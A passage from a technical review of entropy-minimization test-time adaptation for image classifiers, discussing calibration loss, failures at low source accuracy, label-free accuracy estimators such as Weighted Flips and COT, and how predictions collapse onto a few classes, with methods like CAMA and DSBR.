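where η is the step size. This is a positive multiple of ŷv, with ŷ standing for the predicted class, +1 or −1. Now let d be the average features of the test images that truly belong to class +1, minus the average for class −1. The gap between the average logits of the two classes is θ·d, so the step widens it if ŷv·d is positive and narrows it if ŷv·d is negative. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) proves this condition and calls images that narrow the gap harmful.

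The condition does not include the true label of the adapting image. Suppose one feature averages 0.7 in class +1 and 0.3 in class −1, and a second averages 0.3 in class +1 and 0.7 in class −1, so d is (0.4, −0.4). An image of class −1 has the atypical values 0.6 and 0.3, and the model assigns it to class +1. Then ŷv·d is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. The step makes the model more confident in its mistake on this image, but it also moves the two classes further apart on average.

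Something similar may have happened in the exclusion experiment. Images that are misclassified because of noise still contain features the network can use, and their errors are spread across many different classes. When the updates are averaged over a batch, their harmful parts could partly cancel, while the parts that help the network separate image content from noise would add up. Press and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The cancellation would fail if most of the errors favored the same class, because the harmful parts would then add up too.

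Low-entropy predictions are still more often right, as Wang and colleagues observed, but the exclusion experiment shows that adaptation does not need them to be right in every batch. It seems to need features that still separate the classes well enough, and lie close enough to the training classes, for shared updates to move images to the correct side of a boundary. This requirement is weaker than having mostly correct predictions, but much harder to check without labels.

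A wider gap between average logits does not guarantee higher accuracy. Doubling all the weights of the linear classifier doubles the gap without changing the sign of any logit or the predicted class of any image.

### Lower entropy with the same answers

In the toy model of the previous section, entropy can fall without any gain in accuracy. Suppose the factor 2 in the model's logit, 2x, is the only adjustable parameter. Each step of entropy minimization then increases that factor. When the logit reaches 4x, the average entropy on the original data has dropped from 0.36 to 0.20 nats and the average confidence has risen from 84% to 92%, but accuracy is still 84%. Further steps would keep lowering the entropy without changing any predicted class.

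Adaptation on CIFAR-10-C comes close to this. Press and colleagues found that it changed only zero to five predictions per dataset on average. Many more predictions changed on ImageNet-sized datasets, enough for the researchers to estimate a model's accuracy from the changes.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, call a rise in confidence without a change of answer "prediction-preserving sharpening". They studied CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images with captions, which classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. For four adaptation methods on ImageNet-A, they selected the images whose predicted class was the same before and after adaptation. Accuracy on these images cannot change, so any change in calibration error comes from the confidence alone:

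| Method | What it adapts | Images with unchanged answer | Confidence (points) | Entropy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | text prompts | 82.9% | +12.9 | −0.50 | +10.5 |
| TPS | class prototypes | 65.9% | +29.7 | −1.28 | +20.3 |
| TDA | a cache of earlier test images | 89.9% | +8.8 | −0.35 | +8.6 |
| DPE | text and image prototypes | 61.2% | +29.5 | −1.21 | +19.2 |

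All four methods also improved accuracy on the full dataset, from 47.8% to between 49.0% and 58.3%. The fall in entropy thus reflected corrected predictions on some images and unwarranted confidence on many others, and its size does not show how much each contributed. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that entropy minimization in prompt tuning made both wrong and correct predictions more confident. It also found that, although prompt tuning lowers entropy on altered copies of an image, the class predicted from the copies differed from the one predicted from the original for 20.9% of the images.

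Ordinary image classifiers lose calibration too. Entropy minimization raised the calibration error of Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 2.3 to 10.6 points averaged over ImageNet-C, and from 2.9 to 18.7 at severity 5. The 2.9 baseline is close to the error Tan and colleagues measured with re-estimated statistics and far below the source model's error, so it probably already includes re-estimated statistics. If so, the increase comes from the gradient steps. Rusak and colleagues report identical figures and standard deviations for their pseudo-labeling method, which may be a copying error.

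Two runs of the same method can end with nearly equal entropy and very different accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-based method, with different random seeds on images with severity-5 zoom blur, one image at a time. One run finished with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, and another with an entropy of 0.241 and an accuracy of 34.6%. Adapting on single images is especially unstable, but the example shows that final entropy is a poor criterion for choosing between adapted models.

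Sharpening can preserve the ranking of predictions, as it does in the toy model. But after adaptation, more predictions fall below a given entropy threshold even if none has become more accurate, and average confidence overstates accuracy by a larger margin. A user who relies on a fixed threshold or on average confidence therefore needs to recalibrate or refer back to the model before adaptation.

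Jiang and colleagues take the second approach. When adaptation lowers a prediction's entropy, they raise its temperature until the entropy returns to its original value, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Averaged over four ImageNet variants, this reduced the calibration error of TPS from 28.5 to 8.2 points, compared with 5.0 for CLIP without adaptation. The correction relies on the original confidence being about right. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, CLIP was underconfident before adaptation, and sharpening by DPE reduced its calibration error from 5.1 to 1.7 points. Restoring the original entropy raised the error to 5.4.

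## When most predictions are wrong before adaptation

Entropy minimization uses the model's own predictions as its targets, but it can still work when most of those predictions are wrong. Some of the clearest failures start from low source accuracy, yet adaptation has also rescued a model that started at about 2% accuracy and ruined models that started at about 16%.

### Two failures

In the paper that introduced Tent, Wang and colleagues report one case where the method failed. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on SVHN, which contains color photographs of house numbers. Before adaptation, it misclassified 71.3% of the photographs, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, from SVHN to MNIST, Tent lowered the error from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass through the test data and to 8.2% after ten.

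Two older methods that also use the labeled source data during adaptation reached errors of 45.5% and 38.7% on the shift from MNIST to SVHN. The unlabeled photographs therefore contain enough information to improve the classifier, but minimizing entropy without the source data did not use that information.

The other failure is on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The pseudo-labeling method of Rusak and colleagues raised that network's accuracy only from 0% to 0.13%, roughly the level of guessing. Adaptation did help EfficientNet-L2 on the same photographs. This much larger network, trained with 300 million additional images, misclassified 16.5% of them before adaptation. Entropy minimization lowered its error to 15.5%, and pseudo-labeling lowered it to 14.8%.

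### A success from 2% accuracy

So far, the results fit a simple rule in which adaptation works above some level of source accuracy and fails below it. Severe noise breaks the rule. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran Tent with a batch-normalized ResNet-50 on each ImageNet-C corruption at severity 5:

| Corruption | Source accuracy | Accuracy, new statistics | Accuracy, Tent | Gain from entropy step (points) |
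|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.2% | 15.5% | 28.4% | 12.9 |
| Impulse noise | 1.8% | 16.3% | 30.1% | 13.8 |
| Contrast | 5.4% | 24.1% | 25.1% | 1.0 |
| Snow | 16.9% | 34.8% | 47.1% | 12.3 |
| Brightness | 58.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% | 1.5 |
| Average of all 15 | 18.0% | 33.5% | 42.6% | 9.1 |

The entropy step raised accuracy on all 15 corruptions. Its gains on noise were among the largest, even though the model was still wrong on about five images in six after the statistics had changed.

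These gains build up over many batches. With only 1,024 images of Gaussian noise, Tent reached 14.8%, no better than new statistics alone on the full set, and with 10,000 images it reached 20.9%. When Niu and colleagues reset the model after every batch, accuracy was 14.6%, slightly below the 15.5% from new statistics. The same happened on the other 14 corruptions. This fits the earlier finding that the benefit comes from many steps on other images.

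### Equal source accuracy, opposite results

In another test, Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions into a single stream of 750,000 images. The source model's accuracy at severity 5 was again 18.0%. Tent had averaged 42.6% when it adapted to one corruption at a time and was reset in between, but its accuracy fell to 2.3% on the mixed stream.

When corruptions are mixed, each batch contains several of them, so its mean and standard deviation fit none of them well. The model also takes about 11,700 steps without a reset instead of about 780, and models tend to lose accuracy eventually during long runs of entropy minimization. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. At severity 3, where the source accuracy was 39.8%, Tent still gained 1.7 points on the mixed stream.

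Batch size can also change whether Tent helps or hurts. When the Gaussian noise images arrived one at a time, Tent lowered accuracy from 2.2% to 0.1%, the level of guessing. When each update also used the previous 32 images, accuracy reached 28.1%. Both runs used the same images and source model, but a single image gives poor estimates of the batch statistics.

The success of adaptation therefore depends largely on whether new normalization statistics repair the features before the entropy steps begin. Under Gaussian noise, the new statistics recover 13 points of accuracy, which suggests that the features still separate many classes. Schneider and colleagues found that they recover almost no accuracy on ImageNet-A.

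Accuracy after re-estimating batch statistics isn't a reliable cutoff either. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, studied a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which has no batch statistics to re-estimate. Under Gaussian noise at severity 5, its accuracy starts near 18%, but entropy minimization can reduce it to about 2.5%. The digit classifier also got worse, from a starting accuracy of 28.7%. The batch-normalized network improved even though it started lower than both, at 15.5% with new statistics, so any minimum starting accuracy that excluded the two models that got worse would exclude it too.

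### Scattered and concentrated errors

Two models with the same accuracy can make very different errors. Suppose a model is right on 15% of 50,000 images, with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. It labels seven or eight of the 50 herons correctly. If its errors are spread evenly, about 42 other images also receive the label "heron", nearly all from different classes. Herons are still by far the largest group among them, so an update that strengthens what these images have in common mostly strengthens the features of herons. If the model instead labels every image it gets wrong "website", that label covers more than 42,000 images of every kind, and their gradients all favor the same class.

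Rusak and colleagues found errors of the second kind on ImageNet-D, a test set they built from images in six styles. Their ResNet-50 often labeled infographics "website", clip art and paintings "comic book", and sketches "envelope". In these cases it had recognized the style of the image instead of the object. Adaptation changed accuracy as follows:

| Style | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | EfficientNet-L2, before | EfficientNet-L2, after |
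|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 59.9% | 62.7% | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Paintings | 34.9% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 59.1% |
| Clip art | 24.0% | 36.4% | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Sketches | 18.0% | 27.0% | 43.6% | 48.5% |
| Infographics | 10.4% | 14.9% | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| Quick drawings | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Rusak and colleagues suggest that adaptation fails on infographics and quick drawings because the initial error is so high that the pseudo-labels are poor. This is plausible for the quick drawings, but it doesn't explain the infographics, where EfficientNet-L2 started with twice the accuracy of ResNet-50 and lost three quarters of it during adaptation, while ResNet-50 improved.

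Concentrated errors could explain the difference, but the evidence is thin. Rusak and colleagues describe the errors of a ResNet-50, not EfficientNet-L2. The ResNet-50 improved on sketches and clip art despite its bias toward "envelope" and "comic book", so some concentration is evidently tolerable. Concentration can also grow during adaptation. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that when a model collapses, its features become highly correlated and its predictions become biased toward certain classes.

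### Help, harm and inactivity on CIFAR-10-C

The August 2026 study by Guha Majumdar and Saha allows a more systematic check, because it covers 75 conditions with a wide range of source accuracy. They used one network, a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and tested it on 10,000 images per condition in batches of 200. Each method started from a fresh copy of the source model in each condition, so no effects carried over. Averaged over all conditions, new statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points and Tent by 13.3. The gain from the entropy step grew with severity:

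| Severity | Source accuracy | Accuracy, new statistics | Accuracy, Tent | Gain from entropy step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 81.34% | 88.33% | 89.12% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 67.64% | 83.38% | 84.79% | 1.41 |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 1.86 |

The source model did worst on impulse noise at severity 5, with 27.1% accuracy. New statistics raised this to 63.7% and Tent raised it to 67.0%, Tent's largest advantage over the other methods in the study. Here too, low source accuracy did not predict failure. But with the new statistics, the model was already right on almost two thirds of the images before the entropy steps, so this result does not test entropy minimization on mostly wrong predictions.

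On the mild corruptions described earlier, by contrast, the model was already accurate, and adaptation made it slightly worse. On the weakest brightness change, new statistics alone lowered accuracy by 0.79 points and Tent lowered it by 1.14, so the entropy step accounted for about a third of a point of the loss.

The accuracy of a third method, EATA, differed by only 0.09 points on average from that of the new statistics alone. EATA is a variant of Tent that skips some images, including those whose predictions resemble a running average of earlier ones. Its small effect is more likely due to Guha Majumdar and Saha's settings than to the cause they suggest, which is that EATA's filter for uncertain predictions leaves too few images to learn from. They skipped an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the average exceeded 0.05. Niu and colleagues had chosen that cutoff for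 ImageNet but used 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

The cutoff has to depend on the number of classes. If the running average is spread evenly over C classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√C to it, and less confident predictions have higher similarities. The minimum is therefore 0.03 for a thousand classes but 0.32 for ten, so a cutoff of 0.05 would exclude nearly every CIFAR-10 image after the first batch. Guha Majumdar and Saha also used the ImageNet weight of 2,000 for the penalty that keeps parameters near their original values, whereas Niu and colleagues used 1 for CIFAR-10. These settings probably explain the inactivity more than the method does.

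### Estimating accuracy without labels

A user who wants to account for source accuracy has to estimate it without labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for methods that output a set of candidate classes. If nothing restricts how the labels may change, two test sets can have the same distribution of images but different labels, and a method that uses only the images must behave the same way on both. An accuracy estimator would likewise return the same figure for both, even if the model were right on one and wrong on the other, so every estimator relies on an assumption about the shift.

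Four standard estimators make different assumptions:

- Average confidence takes the mean of the top probabilities as the accuracy. This is correct for a calibrated model, as *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) points out, and too high for an overconfident one.
- Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the accuracy on labeled clean data and subtracts the drop in average confidence between the clean and the test data. If clean accuracy is 76% and confidence falls from 80% to 60%, the estimate is 56%. This corrects for any overconfidence the model already had on clean data.
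- Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the threshold method that Kalita and Singh applied to CIFAR-10, takes the share of predictions whose confidence exceeds a cutoff chosen on labeled clean data.
- Confidence optimal transport (COT) assigns a class to every test image so that the classes occur as often as they do in the labeled data. Each assignment costs one minus the probability that the model gave to the class, and the lowest possible average cost is the estimated error.

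COT can detect a prediction bias that average confidence misses. Suppose the labeled data are half herons and half cranes, and the model labels four test images "heron" with 90% confidence each. Average confidence estimates 90% accuracy. To match the labeled class proportions, COT assigns two images to "crane", each at a distance of 0.9 from the model's prediction, and two to "heron", each at a distance of 0.1. The average distance gives an estimated error of 50%. If all four images do show herons, however, COT's estimate is far too pessimistic.

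Under corruption shift, a simple way to estimate accuracy is to re-estimate the normalization statistics and then use average confidence. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the expected calibration error, which averaged only 2.7 points with new statistics in measurements by Tan and colleagues. This method estimates accuracy after the statistics are updated, which is more relevant to the entropy steps than source accuracy.

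### Weighted Flips

Press and colleagues estimate source accuracy from the way predictions change during adaptation. They reason that an accurate model's features already form good clusters, so entropy minimization should change few of its predicted classes, whereas poorly clustered features should produce many changes. Their method, Weighted Flips, has four steps:

1. The source model classifies 1,000 test images. Each image receives a weight equal to its confidence percentile, so the most confident predictions have weights near 1 and the least confident near 0.
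2. The model adapts for 1,000 steps with RDumb, an entropy-based method that resets the model at regular intervals.
3. The adapted model classifies the same images again, and the weights of all images whose predicted class changed are added up to a score x.
4. A curve converts the score into an accuracy estimate. For a ResNet-50 it is 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

Press and colleagues fitted the curve to clean ImageNet images and to the corruptions that ImageNet-C sets aside for tuning, so the method needs labels for those images but not for the test set. A score of 0 gives an estimated accuracy of about 76%, close to the network's accuracy on clean images, and a score of 100 gives 47%. The curve never falls below about 4.5%, so it can't identify a model that is wrong on every image.

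They compared the five methods on 23 datasets with a ResNet-50. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | COT | Weighted Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 10.1 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 23.2 | 19.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Infographics | 54.1 | 50.6 | 36.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Obfuscated images | 99.9 | 96.3 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
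| ImageNet-A | 45.1 | 41.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 21.6 |
| Average of all 23 | 26.02 | 22.29 | 11.81 | 8.17 | 5.75 |

On the obfuscated images, which are adversarially altered, the model must have been almost certain of its predictions and almost always wrong. COT was nearly exact there, probably because the predictions fell into only a few classes. This dataset accounts for much of ATC's high average. Without each method's worst dataset, the averages are 7.8 for ATC, 7.2 for COT and 5.0 for Weighted Flips.

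No method estimated accuracy to within 20 points on ImageNet-A, where adaptation has almost no effect. The true accuracy there is zero, so Weighted Flips must have estimated about 22%, which is higher than the source accuracy on many corruptions where Tent works well. All 23 datasets are ImageNet-scale, so the results may not carry over to smaller ones such as CIFAR-10-C.

### Broader tests and newer estimators

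*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) tested ten label-free estimators, including DoC, ATC and COT, on 29 datasets with 1,444 models. It counted an estimator as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its estimates and true accuracy across models exceeded 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10-C, four on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and one on each of ImageNet-A and Waterbirds.

On Waterbirds, COT had a correlation of −0.96, so it rated better models as worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that estimators fail on such data because models are overconfident in certain groups. For COT, a more direct cause is probably that the test set contained only waterbirds on land, so a perfect model would assign every image to one class. COT counts any difference from the class mixture in the labeled data as error.

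Some newer estimators use a second model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that an estimator based only on the tested model's outputs inherits that model's biases. Their method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's predictions to match the tested model's confidence. It then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measures how well the tested model agrees with the average. A threshold chosen on labeled data, as in ATC, converts the agreement scores into an accuracy estimate.

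On 18 test sets, FRAP had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 12.30 for average confidence, 8.45 for ATC, 7.65 for COT and 6.72 for a variant of COT with a threshold. Li and colleagues did not test Weighted Flips, and they used different datasets from Press and colleagues, so FRAP's 6.53 is not comparable with the 5.75 that Press and colleagues reported. FRAP was the best method on only six of the 18 sets. On MNIST its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence. When random predictions replaced CLIP's, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.10, which means much of its performance does not depend on CLIP.

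An accuracy estimate made before adaptation can't show whether the updates are helping, so *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy while the model adapts. It compares the model's predictions with those it makes when dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, and treats disagreement as a sign of error. Across six adaptation methods, its estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points more accurate than those of four other estimators. A collapsed model can predict the same wrong class with or without dropout, so disagreement alone would miss the collapse. Lee and colleagues therefore extended the estimate to cover adaptation failures and used it to decide when to restore the model.

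## How predictions collapse onto a few classes

A collapsed model confidently assigns nearly every input to one or a few classes. Collapse usually starts when the shift causes the model to predict some classes more often than they occur and others less often. Entropy minimization can then widen this skew, because each update starts from the predictions the previous one produced.

Researchers define collapse in different ways. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) calls a model collapsed once it stops predicting some class that still occurs in the data. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for any adapted model that is less accurate than the source model, whether or not its predictions are skewed. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026), a study of vision-language models, requires that the model assign more than half of the stream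 to one class. Counts of collapses from different papers are therefore not comparable.

### Moving features and a fixed boundary

Nielen and colleagues describe a feedback loop:

1. After training, the images of each class form a cluster in feature space, and the final layer's decision boundary runs between the clusters.
2. A distribution shift moves the clusters while the boundary stays in place. Images that cross it now count toward the neighboring class, so the model over-predicts that class before any adaptation.
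3. Entropy minimization moves features away from the boundary on whichever side they lie. It tightens the misplaced images and the ones that belong there into a single cluster.
4. Neighboring images receive similar gradients, so this cluster draws in more images from near the boundary. The next update starts from a larger skew.

The toy model from the earlier sections gives a numerical example of the loop. It has a single feature x and a logit of 2x. Its two classes are scattered around x = +1 (positive) and x = −1 (negative), and its accuracy is 84%.

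Now a shift lowers every value of x by 1.5. The class averages move to −0.5 and −2.5, both on the negative side of the boundary. The model still classifies 99% of the negative class correctly, but only 31% of the positive class. It predicts "negative" for 84% of inputs, and its accuracy drops to 65%. Average entropy also drops, from 0.36 to 0.27 nats, because most inputs now lie further from the boundary.

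Suppose adaptation can change only a shift parameter b, like the β of a normalization layer, so that the logit becomes 2(x + b). Setting b to 1.5 would undo the damage. But under the two-class gradient formula, every input predicted positive pushes b up and every input predicted negative pushes it down. Averaged over the data, the upward pushes come to 0.023 and the downward pushes to 0.080, so b falls:

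| b | Predicted negative | Positive class recognized | Accuracy | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (correct) | 50% | 84% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 0 (start) | 84% | 31% | 65% | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | 92% | 16% | 58% | 0.20 |
| −1 | 97% | 7% | 53% | 0.14 |
| −2 | 99.7% | 0.6% | 50% | 0.05 |

The correct value of b has the highest entropy in the table because the two classes overlap heavily, so gradient descent moves away from it. If the class averages had been +3 and −3 in training, the same shift would put them at +1.5 and −4.5, still on opposite sides of the boundary. Nearly all the uncertain inputs would then belong to the positive class, most of them on the correct side, and they would push b up toward 1.5. Whether entropy minimization amplifies or corrects a displacement thus depends on how well separated the classes are.

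Re-estimating the batch statistics would fix the toy model before the first entropy step, because subtracting the new average of −1.5 moves both classes back to their original positions. Group and layer normalization cannot remove a shift that is visible only when images are compared. The correction also works only if the batch contains both classes. If a batch contained only negatives, subtracting its average would put the boundary in the middle of the negative class.

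Hoang and colleagues analyze a related two-class model mathematically. The model stores an estimated center for each class and moves that center toward the average of the inputs it has just assigned to the class. Let D be the distance between the true class averages, and ε the share of inputs labeled 0 that really belong to class 1. The average of the inputs labeled 0 is then (1 − ε)D away from the class 1 average, and the center for class 0 moves toward that point. If ε stays at 25%, the center stops a quarter of the way to the class 1 average. It moves further only if ε grows, and the model collapses if ε keeps growing until the model labels every input 0.

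Hoang and colleagues start this model with perfect centers and create errors by flipping labels. In their setting, persistent errors in one direction are therefore enough to cause collapse, whatever their origin. The model adapts by averaging instead of minimizing entropy, so the exact condition does not carry over to Tent.

### Geysers in the fog

Nielen and colleagues compared a model's predicted classes before and after entropy minimization in four cases, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization. Two cases come from ImageNet-C and two from Camelyon, a collection of microscope images from five hospitals that show lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients. For Camelyon, the model has to classify the tissue as normal or tumor. They trained it on images from hospital 2 and adapted it to images from hospital 4 or 5.

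| Test data | Over-predicted class | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes many photographs look like geysers. In a similar fog run, the predictions concentrated on a single class within a few hundred batches. At hospital 5, the model labeled at least 70% of the tumor images "normal" before adaptation and all of them afterwards. At hospital 4, entropy minimization reduced a skew toward "normal" from 13 percentage points to less than 3, as it would in the toy model with well-separated classes.

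On Camelyon, much of the initial loss of accuracy seems to come from a misplaced boundary. Across all pairs of hospitals, the unadapted ResNets had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) of 87.4%, but their AUROC for ranking tumor images above normal ones averaged 97.0%. The toy model behaves the same way, since lowering every x by the same amount leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. The clusters may still have merged for some pairs of hospitals, despite the high average AUROC.

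### Does the early skew cause the collapse?

Nielen and colleagues call prediction bias the "root cause" of collapse. The skew does come first, but the four cases don't separate it from other differences between the datasets. In particular, a skew implies errors. If a model labels 85% of images "normal" and only half of them are, it must be wrong on at least 35%. The model's balanced accuracy before adaptation was 64% at hospital 5 and 92% at hospital 4, so low accuracy would have predicted the collapse equally well. (The 92% probably comes from a different run, because a 62.8% share of "normal" predictions limits accuracy to 87%.)

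Kang and Guo report that a large skew did not lead to collapse when they tested a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. Corruption raised the share of predictions going to its most-predicted class from 10% to 25%. Tent then lowered that share to 20%, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 81.9%. In a vision transformer, Tent raised the share from 16% to 20%, but accuracy still improved by almost two points. These figures are averages over 15 corruptions, so a collapse on one of them might not show. A 25% share is also only two and a half times a class's true frequency in a ten-class problem, whereas the model predicted "geyser" more than a hundred times as often as it occurred.

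Collapse may not require a large initial skew either, since Tent also collapses on long or mixed streams. How much the skew grows during adaptation could be a better warning than its initial size. *Adapt in the Wild* measures this growth inside the network by passing a central feature, which represents the data as a whole, through the final layer. The more confident the resulting prediction, the more the features lean toward one class. Under severe shift, this bias grew faster and faster early in adaptation, before the collapse. Gradients also spike during a collapse, and Nielen and colleagues regard the spike as a symptom.

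The best evidence for a causal role comes from an intervention by Nielen and colleagues, who changed only how much each predicted class counts in the loss, then adapted the same source model to the same fog images. The initial skew faded by about batch 400 instead of growing into a collapse. So over-predicted classes help drive the loop through their disproportionate influence on the updates. The experiment doesn't establish that the initial skew determines which models collapse. Testing that would require comparing models with equal accuracy but different skews, which Nielen and colleagues did not do.

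### What low entropy forces

If every image in a batch already ranks the same class first, minimizing entropy must push that class's average probability toward 100%. The proof starts with a single prediction. No probability p_k exceeds the largest one, p_max, so −ln p_k is at least −ln p_max for every class. Entropy is the average of −ln p_k, weighted by the probabilities, and therefore

H ≥ −ln p_max, which means p_max ≥ e^(−H)

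The earlier example, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.90 nats. The bound is therefore 0.41, and the actual maximum is 0.6.

Now let all the images in a batch rank the same class first, and let H̄ be their average entropy. The function e^(−H) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of its values is at least its value at the average:

average probability of the class ≥ average of e^(−H) ≥ e^(−H̄)

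If the average prediction entropy is 1 nat, the predicted class has an average probability of at least 37%. This minimum rises to 61% at 0.5 nats and 90% at 0.1 nats.

Kang and Guo prove this bound as one of two propositions about collapse. Its premise is strong, because if the model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, the predicted classes have already collapsed. The bound adds only that the model must also become certain. Without the premise, low entropy does not force collapse. For example, a batch of herons and cranes, all classified correctly and with near certainty, also has an entropy close to zero.

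If the model ranks the class first on only a share q of the images, then by the same argument the class's average probability is at least q · e^(−H̄), where H̄ is now the average entropy on those images. This bound never exceeds q, so it can't explain how "geyser" grew from a quarter of the predictions to nearly all of them. That growth requires the model's top class to change on many of the images.

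Kang and Guo argue that once the premise holds, it continues to hold, because an entropy step raises each image's top logit the most. But the images share the same scales and shifts, so a step can still change an image's top class. The premise is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, to persist in a strongly skewed batch.

### Compressed features in vision-language models

Kang and Guo's other proposition addresses where the initial skew comes from in vision-language models such as CLIP. The image features of these models all point in roughly similar directions, and corruption makes them more alike, an effect Kang and Guo call feature compression. For a standard CLIP model on CIFAR-10-C, severity-5 Gaussian noise raised the average cosine similarity between images from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means identical directions. Images with similar features get similar predictions.

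The proposition assumes that all image features, scaled to length 1, lie within a distance ε of one common direction. The text for each class has some similarity to that direction, and ρ is the lead of the closest text over the runner-up. Moving from the common direction to an individual image changes each similarity by at most ε, so the lead shrinks by at most 2ε. If ρ is greater than 2ε, every image ranks the leading class first, and the average probability of that class is at least

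1 − (K − 1) · e^(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

where K is the number of classes and τ is the model's temperature. The entropy bound then applies, and the two propositions together lead from compressed features to total collapse.

Real data do not meet this condition at the start of adaptation. Under the same Gaussian noise, CLIP classified 37.9% of the images correctly before adaptation, but it would have been right on only 10% if it had predicted the same class for every image. An average similarity of 0.92 implies that features typically lie about 0.29 from their common direction, so ρ would have to exceed 0.57 for the condition to hold. The propositions describe the state a collapsing model approaches, but they do not show that the skew grows early in adaptation, which is an empirical finding.

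Kang and Guo measured that growth by running Tent on seven vision-language models, with the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5:

| Model | Corruptions with collapse | Feature similarity before Tent, where it collapsed | Feature similarity before Tent, elsewhere | Top-class share after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 80% |
| SigLIP | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 77% |
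| MetaCLIP | 0 | – | 0.79 | – |
| EVA-CLIP | 1 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 61% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 11 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 73% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 15 | 0.88 | – | 96% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 15 | 0.91 | – | 95% |

For a given model, Tent collapsed on the corruptions that compressed the features more. But the level of compression at which collapse occurs differs between models. ConvNeXt-CLIP collapsed at a similarity of 0.68, while MetaCLIP remained stable at 0.79. The two ResNets collapsed on every corruption, perhaps partly because they kept their stored batch statistics in this experiment and so did not get the correction that usually helps batch-normalized networks most.

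Kang and Guo's own method, CAMA, adds a second term to the loss:

average entropy + λ · KL(p̄ ‖ π)

Here p̄ is the average prediction of the batch, π is a reference mix of classes, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far p̄ is from π. CAMA estimates π from how the first few batches rank the classes, because corruption distorts this ranking less than it distorts the probabilities. It chooses λ so that the two terms have gradients of similar size, then reduces it when the batch is small compared with the number of classes. Kang and Guo prove that if all predictions in a batch are identical and λ is greater than 1, the minimum of this loss gives every class some probability. If λ is below 1, the minimum is still a total collapse.

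With CLIP ViT-B/16, CAMA reached 79.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 61.2% for the unadapted model and 62.0% for Tent. On ImageNet-C, CAMA reached 34.9%, compared with 24.5% for the unadapted model and 25.2% for Tent. CAMA was the most accurate method tested in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

Kang and Guo present π as an estimate of the class distribution in the stream, but their smoothing keeps it almost uniform. Its largest entry can exceed its smallest by only about 17% under their bound, so π cannot represent a stream in which one class is five times as common as another. The benchmarks have balanced classes, so a nearly uniform π is correct for them. When images of the same class arrived close together, CAMA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell to 56.0%, below that of the unadapted model. Mixing each batch with images from a store of 600 earlier ones raised accuracy to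 67.2%.

### Giving each predicted class equal weight

Nielen and colleagues' intervention is a method called Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR). It keeps Tent's entropy loss but divides each image's entropy by K times the share of its predicted class, where K is again the number of classes. For two classes predicted 85% and 15% of the time, the weights are

1 / (2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and 1 / (2 × 0.15) = 3.33

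Each class then contributes half of the total weight. In the fog example, an image labeled "geyser" would start with a weight of 0.004, compared with 1 for an image whose predicted class has the average share of 0.1%.

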